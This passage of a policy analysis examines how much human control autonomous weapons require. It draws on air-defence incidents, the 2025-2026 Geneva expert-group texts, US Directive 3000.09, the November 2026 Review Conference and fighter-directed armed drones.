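As operators moved from controlling engagements to supervising them, armed forces trained crews for the smaller role and came to treat it as normal. Governments hardly debated the change because the weapons were defensive and already in service. When diplomats later looked for examples of acceptable human control, they found these systems. Bode and Watts therefore regard the 28 systems in their catalogue as a warning about what states have come to accept and reject present practice as a baseline.

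In the Geneva debate, one proposal required that people be able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore objected, citing a hypothetical autonomous air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Hawley's account of Patriot confirms that air defence can leave people only seconds to act. But the proposal covered autonomous weapons in general, including ones that might spend hours searching for targets. The objection therefore used a practical limit in air defence as a reason to require less human control over weapons that do not have that limit.

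The evidence that a norm exists is weaker than the evidence that operators' roles have shrunk. A catalogue of systems shows what the machines can do, but not what every force permits or believes to be right. The US Air Force, for example, withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire after the shootdowns of 2003 rather than simply accept the system's automatic mode.

Bode and Watts can answer that such restrictions changed tactics but did not lead anyone to reconsider how far to automate. The US Army did keep the automatic mode, and Hawley describes officials who were satisfied if somebody was sitting at the console. This is good evidence of a norm in one army, but much weaker evidence of one in the other armed forces with air defence systems, which number at least 88.

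### The case for a firmer rule

Campaigners accept much of this record but see it as a reason for a treaty. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

Reports from Gaza support campaigners' fear that under pressure, a flexible standard of human control will exist in name only. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Israeli operators often spent only twenty seconds on each person proposed as a target by a system called Lavender, and about 10 percent of its proposals were reportedly wrong. At that speed, one operator could approve 180 targets in an hour, about 18 of them mistakenly. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the targets, but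 campaigners do not want a rule to accept this kind of approval.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes more specific limits in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The paper calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would allow the others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank remains a military object wherever it goes, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the afternoon, and a weapon launched in between would not detect the change. Buildings also change use, as the school in Minab did, and the ICRC's limit would have prohibited any autonomous weapon from attacking the school.

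The missiles that hit the school were Tomahawks sent to a place that people had chosen. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have stopped the Pentagon from launching them, so one could conclude that governments should instead regulate how military staffs choose targets. Campaigners can reply that the two kinds of rule are compatible. When planning fails, a person near the target sometimes notices the mistake, as a pilot might on seeing a red cross on a vehicle, and a weapon that completes the attack alone removes that chance.

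The United States complains instead that fixed thresholds would hamper its forces against enemies who ignore them. The ICRC told the Geneva meeting that the measures in the draft set no particular limit on area or time and already reflect what armed forces do. This should make the measures easier to accept, but it limits what they could achieve, because a commander who already takes these precautions would have little to change.

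The Jagvivek case also exposes a gap in the ICRC's limit. The Harpoon's users aimed at a hulk on a naval range, but the missile hit a freighter. Restricting what people may aim at protects others only if the weapon can distinguish them from the intended target, so the limit also depends on a requirement that the weapon identify targets reliably.

### Proposals to replace live control

Other writers would not require a person to be watching at the moment of attack. The philosopher Nathan Wood has defended some weapons that work without live oversight. The air defence record lends some support to this position. The crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute to decide and almost no evidence except the computer's classification. A supervisor in that position delays the attack and can be blamed for mistakes, but contributes hardly any judgement. It might be better to ask whether the people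 who switched the weapon on had good reason to expect lawful results where it was used and for as long as it was active. They might well have good reason to expect this of a warship's anti-missile gun in an empty ocean.

Patriot also illustrates the risk, because without live oversight its programmers' overly broad criteria would have been enough to trigger the launch at the Tornado. A defender of such weapons can answer that the position covers only some of them, and that automatic fire was unsuitable in a sky full of friendly aircraft. That seems right, but it shifts the burden to whoever decides which places are suitable.

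Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) suggests a way to record such a decision. Devitt borrows the idea from medicine, where patients can write down in advance which treatments they would accept if they became unable to choose. A commander would similarly write an "advance control directive", authorising an autonomous system to take certain actions in circumstances that may arise too fast, or too slowly, for anyone to supervise.

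Putting orders in writing gives people time to think and leaves a document that an investigator can read afterwards. The medical comparison is imperfect because patients accept risks to themselves, while commanders would mostly be accepting risks to other people. Written orders also cannot help if people forget what they permit, as the officer who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 may have forgotten which mode the launchers were in.

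### From the December 2025 draft to the September 2026 text

The Geneva debate took place in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. It had three years to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument.

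The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, shows how far the group had got before its last year. The group adopted a final version on 4 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes that version as non-binding and reports that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
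|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | Weapons and technology in a "functionally integrated combination" | Weapons and technology "operating together" |
| What it can do | Identify, select and engage a target | The same, "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Human role while it does so | No intervention by a human operator in these tasks | No intervention by a human being operating the system |
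| People set the target's parameters | The system still counts as autonomous | The same, with an exception for a specific group of targets that people have determined |
| Standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Ethical considerations | States should give them due regard | Removed |

The change in the first row may widen the definition. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station was not functionally integrated with the battery, which can fire without the data, but the two might well be "operating together". The group's chair said the new words meant much the same as the old ones, which Sari doubts. Read literally, the new words could make target-finding software on a distant server part of an autonomous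 weapon, and states might then have to review its legality as they do for weapons. Ekelhof complained in 2018 that the debate ignored such software. The new wording may cover some of it, perhaps by accident, but only where it feeds a weapon that can attack without a human operator's intervention.

Delegations argued over the new word order in "control and human judgement". Israel preferred it because "human judgement and control" could suggest continuous human control while a weapon operates. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. Britain supported the new order and answered that human control is only one of several kinds of control that a lawful attack may need. For example, a timer that switches a weapon off after ten minutes is a control, although no person acts at that moment.

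The ICRC said that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a particular attack. A timer or a boundary on a map can help limit those effects, but a person must still judge whether the attack should happen. The delegations did not agree on how close to the attack that judgement must be made. Israel accepts judgement exercised through weapon design and mission planning. Bangladesh feared that a reference to indirect control would let human involvement become remote or procedural.

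Several safeguards were removed before the text was final. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that cut references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also says the text now refers only to international humanitarian law, the law of war, instead of all international law. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair described the final wording slightly more broadly, as covering international law applicable in armed conflict.

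Only some of the lost wording was in the December draft, which referred to ethics, to design and development, and to international law as a whole, but did not require weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable. The ICRC found those words in the July 2026 draft, so they were added and removed within a few months. Of these requirements, the Jagvivek's crew would have had most reason to want reliability.

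The December draft also asked states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. By the last session the draft no longer included the limit on the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Such a limit could have mattered on the Gettysburg, which fired at one friendly jet and then at another within about a minute. If a crew has to renew its permission after one shot, somebody has a moment to call for a stop before the next.

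### Whether three existing weapons fall under the text

Shortly before the group adopted the definition, the chair stated for the record how to read it. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, so a system's purpose does not matter. The chair also explained that the exception for a "specific group of targets" covers a group that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon finds members of it, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

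**An F-16 with JDAMs** is outside the definition because a JDAM cannot identify or select targets, and the pilot has to consent to the release. Ekelhof's pilot has almost no independent knowledge of the target, but the definition depends on whether a human intervenes, not on how much that person knows. The B-2 that bombed the Chinese embassy would be outside it for the same reasons.

**A Patriot in automatic mode** probably falls within the definition. The computer identifies a track, assigns a launcher and fires unless the crew stops it. The chair's understanding rules out arguments from purpose, so a government could not exclude the mode on the grounds that it exists to destroy ballistic missiles, which have nobody aboard. A Patriot missile also killed an F/A-18 pilot in 2003. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a commander could not take Patriot outside it by choosing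 the semi-automatic mode, but that choice would be one way of providing the human judgement that the text requires.

An anti-ship missile that searches for its target is harder to classify. In 1982, Argentine pilots found a group of ships and fired Exocets at it, much like the chair's example of a formation. Those missiles would probably fall outside the definition, even though a seeker made the final choice of ship. The same missile would fall inside it if fired into an area to hit any vessel of a certain size. This fits awkwardly with the rule about capability, because the missile has the same capability in both cases and only its users' knowledge differs.

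The United Nations transcript of 31 August records Ireland's concern about a loophole, since an operator's assessment of a group of targets becomes less accurate the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed taking account of the time and circumstances of the attack, and several states supported this. The chair's later explanation of the exception mentions no time limit. A crew could therefore claim the exception whether it identified a formation three minutes or an hour before its missile arrived, although many other ships may enter the area in an hour.

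Bangladesh and others preferred the phrase "a group of specific targets", which would have required people to determine each target in the group. The pilots in 1982 probably picked out one ship, other than the Atlantic Conveyor. Under the wording Bangladesh preferred, a missile free to hit any ship in the formation would not have qualified for the exception.

### The American directive on autonomy in weapons

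The Pentagon already has its own rule, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. Sari and the Lieber Institute, writing in 2026, still describe the version of 25 January 2023, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Geneva's exception for a specific group of targets closely resembles this definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

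| Weapon | Geneva text | US directive |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 with JDAMs | Outside | Semi-autonomous |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Probably inside | Autonomous, under an operator's supervision |
| Anti-ship missile fired at a formation that the crew has found | Probably outside | Semi-autonomous |
| Anti-ship missile sent to find any ship of a given type | Inside | Autonomous |

The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that the directive's categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The directive also requires realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Both requirements are relevant to the failures at sea. On the Vincennes, for example, the large screens did not show an aircraft's altitude, an omission that a tester would probably question.

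The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot appears to qualify for this second exemption when it defends a base. The exemption makes military sense because these defences have the least time to wait for a person to decide. But the kind of weapon with the best-documented failures of supervision can therefore be developed and fielded without the most senior review.

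"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A system that shoots down drones over a ship may need less human input than one that searches for targets in a city. At the Geneva session in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith would be a poor test of the cases in the record. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes and the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado apparently acted in good faith, but they lacked accurate information or the time to get it.

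### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the convention met in November to decide what to do with the September text. Support for negotiating a binding treaty had been growing. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states in August ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 states supported binding rules by the time of the conference, and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The convention works by consensus, so one state's objection can block a decision.

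The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews reports that the expert group received two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

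Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, attributes the outcome mainly to Russia. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks from the first day, while the American delegates had sought a compromise. In September, Russia said that human control is important but that each state should choose its own form of it. Turkey joined the consensus on the September text but stated for the record that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

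For now, states have a shared definition but no agreed duty beyond existing law. The definition is still likely to matter, because any later treaty will probably not cover weapons outside it. Existing law applies to every weapon, and a government that wanted better control over planned bombing could strengthen its own targeting procedures without waiting for an agreement in Geneva.

### Crewed fighters that command armed drones

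The US Air Force is developing armed drones to fly alongside crewed fighters, directed by a pilot in the fighter. One of them, the YFQ-44A, fired a missile at a simulated target in July 2026. The pilot would operate several weapons that can move and sense for themselves, and would also be something like a commander.

The pilot's orders could determine how the rules apply. If the pilot tells a drone to attack two particular aircraft on the display, people have selected the targets, and the attack resembles a missile shot beyond visual range. If the pilot tells it to attack anything hostile that enters an area, the drone selects the targets and is used as an autonomous weapon. The same drone may be able to follow both orders. A definition based on capability would then cover it regardless of its orders, but the exception for a specific group of targets might exempt it on some missions.

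If drones must instead ask for permission before each shot, a pilot with four drones, each proposing one target a minute, would have at most 15 seconds for each proposal. That is less than the 20 seconds that operators in Gaza reportedly spent. The pilot would also see mostly what the drone had reported, so a friendly aircraft that the drone had mislabelled would appear on the display as an enemy. A second drone that had received the same label over the network could not independently confirm it. Unless the pilot has another source of evidence, permission given this way is little more than a formality.

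Horowitz and Scharre could still find meaningful control here if the pilot knew the situation well and made a conscious choice. Bode and Watts would expect the pilot's role to shrink as the number of drones grows. Ekelhof's approach would focus on the people on the ground who write the mission data files and set the rules of engagement, and who may influence a shot more than the pilot does. The ICRC's limit would allow the drones to attack fighters and missiles but not airliners. It would not protect friendly pilots, because their aircraft are also military by nature.

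An enemy can also jam the link between the fighter and its drones. A rule that requires permission for every shot would make a drone hold its fire when the link fails, and commanders may dislike losing an expensive aircraft that could have defended itself. Under Devitt's proposal, they could authorise certain shots before take-off. Turkey has recorded an interpretation of the September text that would allow this, in which a system may act autonomously, including to protect itself, within limits that a person has approved beforehand.
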